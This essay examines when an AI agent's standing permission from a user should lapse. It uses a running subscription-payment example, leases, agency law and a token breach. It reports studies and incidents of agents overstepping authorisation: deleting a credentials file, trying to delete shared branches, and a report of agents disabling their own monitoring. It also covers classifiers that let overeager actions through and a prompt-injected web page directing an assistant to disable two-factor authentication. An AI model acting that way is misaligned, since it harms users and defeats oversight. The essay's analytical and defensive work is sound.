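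Another of its examples shows how an instruction can remain in force while its effects change. A user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company web page, which an attacker has altered to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The user hasn't withdrawn the instruction, but the assistant should stop and ask whether the user really wants these steps. It can question one part of the instruction without deciding that the whole instruction has expired.

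Dana's agent should ask about the design tool for the same reason, but she may not answer before the renewal date. The agent could then follow OpenAI's preference for reversible actions. When a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, for instance, the Model Spec recommends offering to archive them instead. The agent could find out whether the supplier gives refunds, or whether Dana could reopen a lapsed account with her files intact. If she can get a refund, it could pay and tell her how to claim one. If she can reopen the account, it could let the subscription lapse and tell her she can reopen it. If neither choice is reversible, the agent has to weigh the extra $105 against the loss of her files, and it can't tell from Monday's permission, even though that is still in force, which she would mind more.

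## The case for permissions that expire

The doubled price gives Dana's agent a reason to hesitate over the design tool. Many permissions become outdated without any such sign. If Dana gives up design work next spring, the supplier will send the usual bill, the agent will pay it, and nobody will have a reason to reread Monday's message.

The best argument for expiry is that people are far more likely to notice when a permission they still want ends than when one they no longer want continues. If a permission they want expires, something they rely on stops working, and they can restore the permission. If an unwanted permission continues, they have usually stopped thinking about what it covers, so they are unlikely to revoke it. Expiry therefore prevents an agent from keeping power just because its principal forgot about it, which can happen when permissions are presumed to continue.

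Suppose that each month there is a 2 percent chance that Dana stops wanting an arrangement but never revokes her agent's permission for it. After three years, the chance that the agent is acting on a permission she no longer wants is about 52 percent. If the permission expires every year unless she renews it, and she renews only what she still wants, that chance never rises above about 22 percent. The 2 percent figure is invented, but with any monthly chance above zero, the risk keeps growing until the permission ends.

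Researchers have studied how to end permissions less than how to store information. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works for their survey of always-on agents and found more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or giving it up.

### How a lease works

Leases come from research on shared files. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a lease as an agreement that gives its holder certain rights over property until a set time. The paper deals with networks in which each workstation keeps local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves time, but it goes out of date when somebody changes the original. Workstations could check with the server before every read, but handling those checks would take up much of the server's capacity. The server could instead notify workstations of changes, but a workstation can miss a notice when the network fails.

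Under their scheme the server sends the file with a lease, which in their example lasts ten seconds. Until the lease expires, the workstation can read its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not change the original without the workstation's approval. After that, the workstation must extend the lease before it reads the file again, and it gets the new version if there is one. If someone wants to change the file before the lease expires, the server requests approval from every leaseholder, and each one that approves discards its copy. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change.

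The lease therefore ends even if the two machines can't reach each other, as long as both have a working clock. Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later version of Andrew, another file system of the period, which in effect gave leases that never expired and relied on the server to announce changes. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it let changes go ahead, and the workstation could keep using its old copy until a routine check, made every ten minutes. A permission with no end date that Dana can revoke only by sending a message has the same weakness, and there is usually no routine check to limit it.

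Clocks can fail too, and a workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. For an AI agent, this is a reason to have the harness or the outside service enforce the end date instead of relying on the model to track it.

A longer lease reduces checking but can delay other users. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, one request covers the read that prompted it and about Rt further reads. This cuts the number of requests to 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be if the workstation asked every time. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to about a tenth. The server's total traffic was then only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never ended, so longer terms saved little more. Longer terms also made everyone else wait longer when a leaseholder crashed, and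 a lease on a file that its holder had stopped reading delayed people who wanted to change it.

Payments in Dana's errand come much less often. If a subscription falls due about once a week, then by the same formula a one-day lease eliminates one question in eight, and a thirty-day lease eliminates about four in five. When the term is short compared with the time between payments, the agent still asks before almost every payment.

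Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, eased the trade-off by combining a long lease on each item with a short lease on the whole group. A computer could use its copy of an item only while it held both. In a simulation based on recorded web traffic, grouping could cut the messages that servers handled by 40 percent. Dana could likewise give permission for a year for each subscription and for a month for the errand as a whole. One tap a month would keep everything running, and if she stopped answering, all the payments would stop within a month.

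### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had given Drift tokens that let it access their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records of their own clients. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.

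According to Google's investigators, the intruder used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and then searched it for passwords and access keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

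Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, treats the breach as a textbook case of access that remained after it was no longer needed. Kolhe works on AI agents at Okta, which sells software for managing such access. The investigators describe the theft of working tokens but don't say the access was no longer needed, and many of the victims were presumably still using Drift and wanted it connected.

Statements from two security companies are better evidence about forgotten access. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift. SpyCloud still had a live token to revoke when it learned of the incident, and it had to tell its customers that data about their dealings with it had been exposed. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) reports that Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, before the incident, and that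 Secureworks' Salesforce records were not affected. Nobody had disconnected Drift at SpyCloud, but a lease that expired unless a person renewed it would probably have protected the company anyway.

Expiry would have done less for customers who still used Drift. The intruder also stole refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones run out. This exchange doesn't involve a person, so a thief can renew access just as the program does. A lease guards against forgetting only if renewing it requires something from the principal that the program can't supply. The leases would also have had to be short. If customers had granted thirty-day leases on different dates, about two in three of the stolen tokens would have worked throughout the ten days even without renewal.

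### Phones, tokens and payment mandates

Phones already withdraw some forgotten permissions. Since Android 11, released in 2020, Android has removed an app's access to things like location, camera and microphone when the phone's owner hasn't used the app for a few months. Removing a permission by mistake does little harm, because the app must ask again the next time the owner opens it, and the owner can restore access then. If a permission Dana still wanted were to expire, she might not find out until her accounting software had lapsed.

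Android counts an app as used only when a person uses it, not when it runs in the background. The same distinction matters for Dana's agent, which uses its permission every time it pays a bill. If those payments counted as use, the permission would stay in force even for subscriptions that Dana has forgotten.

Technical standards provide for permissions to expire because of age or disuse. OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens, lets the issuer give each token a lifetime. The Internet Engineering Task Force's security guidance of January 2025 recommends that refresh tokens also expire after a period without use. Under the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a user who will be absent when an agent buys something signs a mandate that describes the purchase and includes an expiry time. Neither the guidance nor the protocol specifies how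 long a permission should last.

An expiry date is a substitute for the event that should end the permission. Kolhe imagines an auditor who finds that an agent read customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on day 10 and the employee concerned had left on day 30. The company answers that the token was valid for 90 days. That explains why the agent still had access, but the company had no reason to want it to have access after day 10. Kolhe proposes that the token expire when the task ends. An expiry date is still useful when nobody records that the task has finished.

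### When the agent is no longer the same

A change in the agent might also end a permission. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, July 2026) is about agents that store lessons, add tools and revise their own procedures as they work. Suppose a user lets a coding agent investigate a failed test. The agent then saves some untrusted output as a rule for future work, or replaces its local test routine with one that sends data over the network. The user approved the agent as it was before the change, but the altered agent still has the permission.

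Zhang and Zhang propose a grant with three parts. The first is a ceiling, the full set of effects the agent may ever have under the grant. The second is the active authority, the portion of the ceiling the agent may use now. The third is a list of the kinds of change the grant can survive. A monitor that the agent can't alter checks every action that matters.

The active authority can shrink at any time, and it can grow when there is evidence that the agent handles it well, such as a record of passed tests. The paper calls this earned authority. The monitor applies the rule P = P′ ∩ B, where the authority in force (P) is the overlap between the authority proposed for the agent (P′) and the ceiling (B). Good performance can never raise B, because the agent produces much of the evidence about its own performance and would otherwise be helping to set its own limit. After twenty correct payments,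 Dana's agent might earn the right to pay bills up to $200 without showing them to her first, but it could not earn the right to pay $250.

If the agent changes in a way that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next action, even when that action is well below the ceiling. The change might be a new model, a new tool, a second agent that takes over part of the work, or a move to a more serious stage of the task. An agent that goes from testing code to publishing it can do more harm, even though the agent itself is the same. Zhang and Zhang don't want every change to end a grant, because that would stop the agent over harmless updates. So if a developer replaced the model behind Dana's agent on Wednesday, her permission would remain in force only if its terms had allowed for that.

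Each grant takes effect through leases, and each action must be fully valid under a single lease. Otherwise an agent could combine two narrow permissions into one that nobody gave. Suppose Dana has one lease that lets the agent pay her existing suppliers and another that lets it open free trials with new ones. If the agent could combine them, it could buy from a new supplier. The single-lease rule prevents this because neither lease covers that purchase by itself. The rule doesn't prevent every harmful combination of separate actions. For example, an agent might read a secret under one lease and reveal it in a message that another lease allows.

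These leases expire after a set number of actions, although Zhang and Zhang say a developer could add a time limit. Dana's instructions cap each payment but not the total, and a lease for four payments would fill that gap by limiting the agent's spending to $800. Zhang and Zhang also suggest removing any part of the active authority that the agent hasn't used for some number of steps. This reduces the harm from accidents, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the agent, because the agent could regain the authority the same way it first earned it.

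Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay within the ceilings the user has issued, provided that the monitor sees every relevant action and never underestimates what the agent can do. If the monitor misses a newly installed tool, the number of forbidden effects has no limit. These conditions are hard to meet because, as they acknowledge, a provider may change a model without telling anyone. They also have not measured how often their rule would interrupt people over harmless changes.

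Conditions outside the agent can matter just as much. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent tested and approved for calm markets. When markets become volatile, the system reduces the agent's authority, for example by requiring human approval for each trade. It can also reject an order that was approved earlier but is still in a queue. The agent has not changed and no expiry date has passed, so a lease based only on time would have let the order through.

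### A day, a week or one task

Suppose payment for Dana's design tool is due on Thursday at $195, and payment for her accounting software is due the following Wednesday at its usual price. She almost certainly wants the accounting software but may not want the design tool.

With a one-day lease, her permission ends on Tuesday. The agent pays for neither product unless she keeps renewing the lease while she travels, which could be as much work as paying the bills herself.

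A one-week lease on the user's permission ends the following Monday. The agent still has permission on Thursday to make a payment she might refuse, but by the Wednesday after the lease ends, it no longer has permission to make one she wants. The lease limits how old her permission can get, but age has little to do with which of these payments she would approve.

The effect of a lease for one task depends on what counts as the task. If the task is a single renewal, the agent pays for the design tool, which comes first, and then stops. If it is the whole errand, the lease never ends, because subscriptions keep falling due. Dana would do better with a separate lease for each existing subscription, good for one payment at roughly last year's price. The agent would then pay for the accounting software and ask about the design tool. Most of the improvement comes from the narrower scope. The lease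 only makes next year's payment require a new permission.

None of these leases should cover her restriction on email, because the agent could do more once it ended.

Critics of expiry can fairly say that the length of any expiry term is a guess. Gray and Cheriton could base their ten-second term on counts of how often workstations read and changed files. Dana's agent has no comparable record of how often she changes her mind, though there are ways to estimate a sensible interval. Defenders can answer that an unlimited permission is also a guess that Dana will want the same thing for as long as the agent runs. She may also know a natural end date, such as "until I'm back on the 20th", which would be a better term than any default a developer could choose.

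### Unfinished work and late revocations

Expiry is nearly harmless in a file system, because the workstation can request an extension from the server and get a reply in a fraction of a second. Dana may take a week to answer her agent. If the agent is moving her accounts from one software plan to another, and the lease ends after it has cancelled the old plan but before it has bought the new one, she is left without either plan.

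Salesloft's customers had a similar problem when Salesforce, as a precaution, disconnected Salesloft's other products as well as Drift. Clari/Salesloft warned them that sales activity would no longer reach their Salesforce records and that automatic rules that relied on those records would not run. Customers had to reconcile the two sets of data before they could reconnect. The disconnection was an emergency measure, but a forgotten expiry date can cut off access just as suddenly.

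A careful agent can avoid some of this. It shouldn't begin a change that it can't finish before the lease ends, and the lease can allow it to complete or undo a step already under way. The agent can also ask for renewal a few days early, while Dana may still be reachable. Gray and Cheriton allowed early renewal too, but noted that an idle workstation would then keep renewing leases for files it wasn't using. An agent that asks early for everything creates the same problem if Dana approves each request out of habit. Her permission then never expires in practice, and she has more messages to deal with.

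A lease can also stay in force after someone tries to revoke it. In the original scheme, the server could not change a file during the term unless the leaseholder agreed. If that rule applied literally to Dana's errand, she would need her agent's consent to withdraw her permission before the week was over. Some access tokens have a milder form of this problem. The outside service confirms only that a token is genuine and in date, without checking with the issuer whether the user has revoked it. If Dana revokes her permission ten minutes after a one-hour token is issued, the token may work for another fifty minutes.

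Developers can limit the delay by making the token expire sooner than the permission behind it. Dana's permission might last a month, while each of the agent's tokens lasts an hour and the issuer replaces it only after checking that her permission still stands. She would have to renew her permission once a month, and a revocation would take full effect within an hour of reaching the issuer. If the agent itself learns that she has revoked her permission, it should stop at once, even if its token hasn't expired.

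## The case for asking what the user would want now

On Thursday Dana's permission is three days old, and she hasn't withdrawn it. It is still in force under a presumption of continuance, or under any lease longer than a few days. Under either rule, the doubling of the design tool's price makes no difference. On the third view, the agent should judge whether Dana would want this payment now. Her words are usually the best evidence of that, and their age is evidence too, but neither is conclusive.

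### How American law judges an agent's authority

American courts judge human agents in roughly this way. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the courts' rules in books called Restatements. Under § 2.01 of its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act.

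The next section, § 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces in full, governs how the agent should read what the principal told it. The agent may do what her words state or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to her objectives, as it reasonably understands them "when the agent determines how to act". If the agent knows what she meant by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise it must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty to her. Dana's agent, acting on Thursday, must therefore take the new price into account when it interprets what she said on Monday.

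Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under § 3.09, it ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". The word "should" means that an agent can't keep its authority by avoiding the question of whether the principal would still agree. Since the test is whether she "would" assent if she knew of the circumstances, authority can end even if she hasn't objected or heard about them.

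In a 2014 essay, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted this Restatement for the Institute, defends reading instructions by the principal's present wishes. An agent owes the principal loyalty, so it should read an instruction for what she wants rather than look for a convenient meaning the words allow. Since the agent acts for her throughout the errand, the wishes that matter are the ones she has when it acts. The rule on revocation fits this argument, because a principal can generally withdraw authority even after agreeing not to. That would be odd if her original words had fixed what the agent may do.

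These rules are a useful standard for AI agents, because courts have long had to decide what people may do when their instructions didn't anticipate what happened. The rules don't bind an AI agent directly, since the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons.

### Silver at twice the price

A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example close to Dana's. A principal wants an agent to buy silver, and the price doubles overnight. The agent might reasonably infer that its authority has ended, or that it should at least hold off.

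Whether an agent told to buy silver should still buy it after the price has risen depends on why the principal wanted it. An investor who thought silver was cheap on Monday no longer has a reason to buy. A manufacturer whose production line will stop without silver may still want some at almost any price, though perhaps only enough for the week. A jeweller who has promised customers a fixed price needs the metal but might rather cancel the orders. All three could have given the same instruction, so an agent that knows only the wording can't tell which reason applies. It can see that the decision has changed, and it can leave that decision to the principal by suspending the purchase and reporting the new price.

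An agent's authority can survive a major change in circumstances. In *Williams v. Paine*, which Chest of Books' *Sec 2747 Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* quotes, a Lieutenant Ransom and his wife had signed a power of attorney in 1859 authorizing the sale of their share of some land in Washington. The share was not sold until late 1864 or early 1865, after the Civil War had begun. The US Supreme Court held that war does not by itself revoke every agency, and that whether it does depends on the circumstances and the kind of agency. The court considered why the couple had wanted to sell. The land was vacant, the taxes on it were heavy, and they wanted the money. A war gives people in that position little reason to change their minds about selling, and the five years that had passed were not conclusive evidence that the agent's authority had ended.

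### Dana's design tool and her company's merger

Dana may have set her $200 limit because no bill under $200 is worth her attention, or because it was just high enough to cover her most expensive existing subscription. If she has told the agent that she doesn't care about anything under $200, then under § 2.02 her known meaning governs, and the agent should pay even if a stranger would hesitate. If her accounting software costs $185 and everything else costs much less, the second explanation is more likely, and the limit is very weak evidence that she would accept a design tool at twice its old price.

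The agent may have other evidence. If Dana used the tool every day last week, she probably wants to keep it. If she last opened it in March, she probably doesn't, at least at $195. Her response to the last price increase from a supplier would be better evidence than either. But the agent has to ask what Dana would choose, which can differ from what it thinks is good value. Someone who has kept a barely used tool for four years may have a reason the agent doesn't know about.

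If the agent is still unsure, its authority has not clearly ended under § 3.09, because it has not reasonably concluded that she would refuse. But § 2.01 requires the agent to reasonably believe that she wants the payment, and an agent that thinks she is as likely to refuse as to agree doesn't believe that. An agent that follows the Restatement should therefore hold this payment and continue with the others.

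Suppose that on Friday Dana's company announces a merger. As with the war in *Williams v. Paine*, the announcement alone doesn't show that she would want the renewals to stop. Mergers often take months to complete, and until then the company still has to keep its accounts. If the accounting software renews monthly, the agent should almost certainly pay. If it renews for a year, the payment is doubtful, because merged companies often keep only one accounting system. So the merger casts doubt on the renewal that seemed safest, even though its price hasn't changed and Monday's message covers it exactly. Neither a price check nor a one-month lease would have caught this.

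If the agent's principal is the company and not Dana, § 3.07 also applies. Under that section, an agent's authority generally ends when a company that is its principal ceases to exist or begins a process that will lead to that. An agent that manages a company's subscriptions would therefore need to know which of the two companies will survive the merger.

### Inferring wishes and inferring permission

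The main objection to relying on Dana's present wishes is that an agent allowed to infer wishes can also infer permission. If the price of silver had halved, the investor might have wanted to buy twice as much. The same reasoning that lets the agent stop buying when the price doubles would also let it buy more when the price falls.

The law allows an agent to make some inferences about what the principal would want. In Open Casebook's example, an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf without being told to, but may not sell the principal's home to pay for the trip. An agent sent to buy first-edition books may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause giving up the principal's right to a trial over something unrelated. In a 2018 case, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement included with a client's hospital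 admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

In that case a court reviewed the lawyer's inference and could refuse to hold the client to the agreement. Dana's agent might reason that she needs her design work to continue, that the supplier's team plan is better value, and that she would surely agree if she weren't travelling. Each step is plausible, but together they lead the agent to buy a product she never asked for. If no one reviews the reasoning before the agent pays, Dana learns of the purchase from her card statement.

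Coding agents already make this kind of mistake. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user casually asked for a cleanup of a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old settings file that held the only copy of the credentials for a live database. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The automatic check of task completion recorded a success because the rubbish was gone. The model was able to delete only the rubbish, but it misjudged how much the user had authorised.

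Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar cases from an internal log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared computer cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. OpenAI has also reported agents that treated routine instructions as wider permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

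### How well Anthropic's classifier judges consent

Anthropic built the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode largely to stop such actions, but also because users were accepting 93 percent of permission prompts anyway. Its 2026 evaluation directly tests whether a model can judge what a user has agreed to.

According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The engineers removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. They removed the tool results mainly because an attacker may have planted text in them. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material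 and reasons before it decides.

The engineers tested this on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and on 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what its user wanted. An employee had refused each of the 52 at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

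The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. By these figures, it allowed about 95 percent of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11 percent of the overeager ones, so its reasoning separates the two fairly well. However, some dangerous actions get through only because the longer reasoning produced a justification for allowing them.

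The 17 percent is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. It amounts to about nine actions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The reasons for the misses matter more here than their rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier covered the action. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the shared history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action once before. The engineers tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

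The classifier counted something that resembled consent as consent, which is the error critics of the third view expect. Dana's "up to $200 each" could cause the same error, because it looks like approval of a $195 payment.

Later results are more favourable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one permission prompt that had been changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those where people approved actions by hand. These results are good reasons to prefer the classifier to a person clicking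 through prompts. They are weaker evidence about judging consent, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an ordinary one the user did not want. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no project of their own at risk.

### When nobody has stated the limit

An automatic permission checker can fail because it reasons badly or because nothing it reads shows what the user wanted. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tried to separate these causes. They gave software maintenance tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, which all have such checkers. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files linked to a range of work tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only that user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

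The three checkers approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that were forbidden under the answer key. They were not measurably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. Stronger models didn't help. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's checker went from missing ten of 24 to missing one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the check, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

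The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so even careful reasoning could not have recovered those rules with certainty. Extra information about the files and jobs made little difference on its own. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help unless the checker also knows that the user meant only her own files. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in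 384 attempts.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so its miss rates don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The answer key also reflects only one interpretation of each request, and some of the "forbidden" actions would have been reasonable under another. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's instructions usually are. Even so, both kinds of error fell, which is hard to explain unless missing limits caused most of them. Dana would probably benefit more from agreeing a limit on price rises on Monday than from having a better model try to infer on Thursday what she wants.

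### Using inference only to narrow a permission

A defender of the third view can accept this evidence and give up half of the view. The agent may infer that Dana would no longer want something, and then stop or ask, but it may never infer that she would want more than she allowed. It may therefore take an action only if her words cover it and the agent judges that she would accept it now. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling is similar in that good performance can never raise it.

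This one-way rule is attractive mainly because it limits the harm a mistake in J can do. If the agent wrongly decides that Dana has lost interest in her accounting software, she loses the use of it for a while, but the agent can't buy the $400 version on a wrong guess that she would like it. The rule also limits what someone can do by deceiving the agent. A forged merger announcement might stop Dana's payments, but it couldn't increase them.

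Anthropic has built much of this rule into Claude Code. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix it. Similarly, only the user can lift a stated restriction. But according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude Code therefore relies more on the classifier to stop the agent than on the agent to notice its own doubt and ask.

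The rule is hard to state because working out what Dana's words cover already takes inference. A driver who could never go beyond the literal instruction, for example, could not stop to refuel. A workable version would let the agent do whatever Dana would have taken for granted on Monday, such as signing in to the supplier's billing page, while facts that emerge later could only reduce what it may do. This is stricter than § 2.02, under which an agent interprets its instructions in light of later facts, whether those facts narrow or widen its authority.

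The rule also forbids the agent to infer that Dana no longer minds it sending suppliers emails she hasn't seen, because lifting that restriction would let it do more. When the agent stops following an instruction, it must not take new actions that she hasn't permitted. If it thinks Dana no longer wants the design tool, it may leave the bill unpaid, but it may not close her account or delete her files.

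The larger weakness is that a model still has to apply the rule. Anthropic's classifier had conservative instructions of this kind when it let 17 percent of the overeager actions through. Some of Yang and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. Codex's checker gives each action separate ratings for user authorisation and risk. With the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Despite rating authorisation as low, the checker allowed the actions because they seemed unlikely to do much harm. A fixed limit outside the model, such as a card that declines any charge above $200, doesn't depend on this judgement, although it would still let the design tool through.

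### When circumstances call for more

The one-way rule does the most harm when almost anyone would agree that the agent should do more. Suppose the price of Dana's accounting software rises from $185 to $204. The supplier will lock the account on Friday, her tax return is due on Monday, and the agent can't reach her. A good human assistant would probably pay the extra $4 and tell her afterwards. An agent under the one-way rule would let the account lock. Dana could reasonably be annoyed, even though the agent had followed her instructions exactly.

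Dana's restriction on email could be just as costly. Suppose a supplier charges her twice and accepts refund requests only until Friday. The agent can draft the email, but it can't send it until she has seen it. She presumably wanted to see anything that went to a supplier in her name, which would include a refund form on the supplier's website, even though a form isn't literally an email. An agent that picks the narrow reading because it is useful has again given itself permission. If Dana doesn't see the draft by Friday, she may lose $195.

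Dana could avoid some of these losses by allowing a margin in advance. If she had said on Monday that the agent could go 10 percent over the limit when it couldn't reach her, it could have made the $204 payment without inferring what she wanted. But she can't anticipate everything, and a general clause such as "use your judgement in emergencies" would restore most of the discretion that the one-way rule removed.

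For software subscriptions, the losses from doing too little are usually small enough to accept, but they can be much larger elsewhere. Suppose Dana also lets an agent adjust the heating in her flat, and it detects a burst pipe and can shut off the water. It would be absurd for it to refuse because her permission covered only the heating. One could add an exception for urgent actions that are small, reversible and clearly prevent a loss. But Codex's checker gave very similar reasons when it approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised. An exception would be safer if Dana or the developer listed the emergencies beforehand, with the action allowed in each. The agent then wouldn't have to decide what counts as an emergency, though it would still do nothing in one that wasn't listed.

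## When asking again is worth the interruption

Under all three positions, the agent eventually has to ask Dana a question. Under a presumption of continuance, it asks when a renewal looks unusual. Under a lease, it needs her to renew, and an agent that judges her present wishes has to ask when it can't tell what they are. Every question takes some of her attention, and she may tap "yes" without reading it, so the agent needs a way to decide which questions are worth sending.

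### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Asking Dana to confirm the payment helps only if she has stopped wanting it without telling the agent, and notices this when she reads the question. The expected benefit of asking is the chance of such an unreported change, multiplied by the chance that the question catches it, multiplied by what the unwanted payment would cost her. The agent should ask when this benefit outweighs the interruption.

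In symbols, suppose that lapses occur at a constant rate λ (lambda) per day. The chance that one has occurred within t days of her last confirmation is

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

If L is the loss from acting after a lapse, s the chance that asking catches the lapse, and c the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

p · s · L > c

These values for Dana are invented. Suppose λ is 0.02 a day and a question costs her $2, or roughly two minutes of her time at $60 an hour. On Thursday, three days after her message, p is about 5.8 percent. Paying a $200 renewal without asking then has an expected loss of $11.65, so a question is well worth $2 if she reads it properly. For a $20 renewal, the expected loss is only $1.16, and the agent should pay without asking. Asking breaks even at a renewal price of about $34 if she catches every lapse, and about $69 if she catches half of them.

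Whether to ask again depends on both the age of the permission and the stakes. If she catches every lapse, asking about the $20 renewal becomes worthwhile a little over five days after her message. Under this rule, the agent in effect presumes that a permission is still in force, but for less time when the action is more expensive.

The constant rate covers only changes that the agent can't see. When the design tool's price doubles, the agent has direct evidence of a change, so 5.8 percent is no longer a sensible estimate. If it thinks Dana is as likely to refuse $195 as to accept it, the expected loss from paying is about $97. Asking her is then worthwhile even if she would catch only one lapse in forty.

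### How often to ask about repeated payments

A standing instruction covers many payments, so the agent also has to decide how often to ask. Suppose it makes a payments a day, each of which would cost Dana ℓ if she no longer wanted it, and it asks her every T days. The questions cost c/T a day. Lapses begin at rate λ, on average halfway between two questions. Each one therefore lasts about T/2 days before the next question, and in that time the agent makes aT/2 unwanted payments. The total daily cost is

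c/T + λaℓT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(λaℓ))

This assumes that she catches every lapse when the agent asks, and that λT is small, so a lapse in any one interval is unlikely. With the same λ and c, and a payment every other day, the interval is about three days if the loss is $40 per payment and ten days if it is $4.

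Because of the square root, the interval is not very sensitive to the numbers. If lapses are four times as frequent as the agent assumes, the best interval is half as long, but an agent that keeps to the old one has a total loss only 25 percent above the minimum. This helps because nobody could state Dana's λ precisely.

Sometimes the agent knows roughly when her wishes will change. Suppose the design tool serves a client project that ends on the 30th. The rate of change might be 0.005 a day for most of the month and 0.2 a day at the end. With $40 at stake in each payment, the agent would ask about every six days at first and every day near the end. If nearly all the risk falls on the 30th itself, asking once between that date and the next payment is better than any regular schedule, because her wishes are very unlikely to have changed by the 29th. Rabbi Judah's seasonal checks on stored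 wine follow the same pattern.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to long computer tasks, drawing on research into inspection schedules for railway tracks and factories. Their model also counts the time the user spends finding and correcting the first error, and the time the agent spends redoing every step from there on. In one example, a five-step task where each step succeeds between 70 and 90 percent of the time, the best schedule has separate checks after the second and third steps but only one for the last two.

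They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The model is about an agent's mistakes, though, while Dana's problem is her own change of mind. It also assumes that a user who checks a wrong result will notice the error. In a pilot with eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials.

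### What a 93 percent acceptance rate can't show

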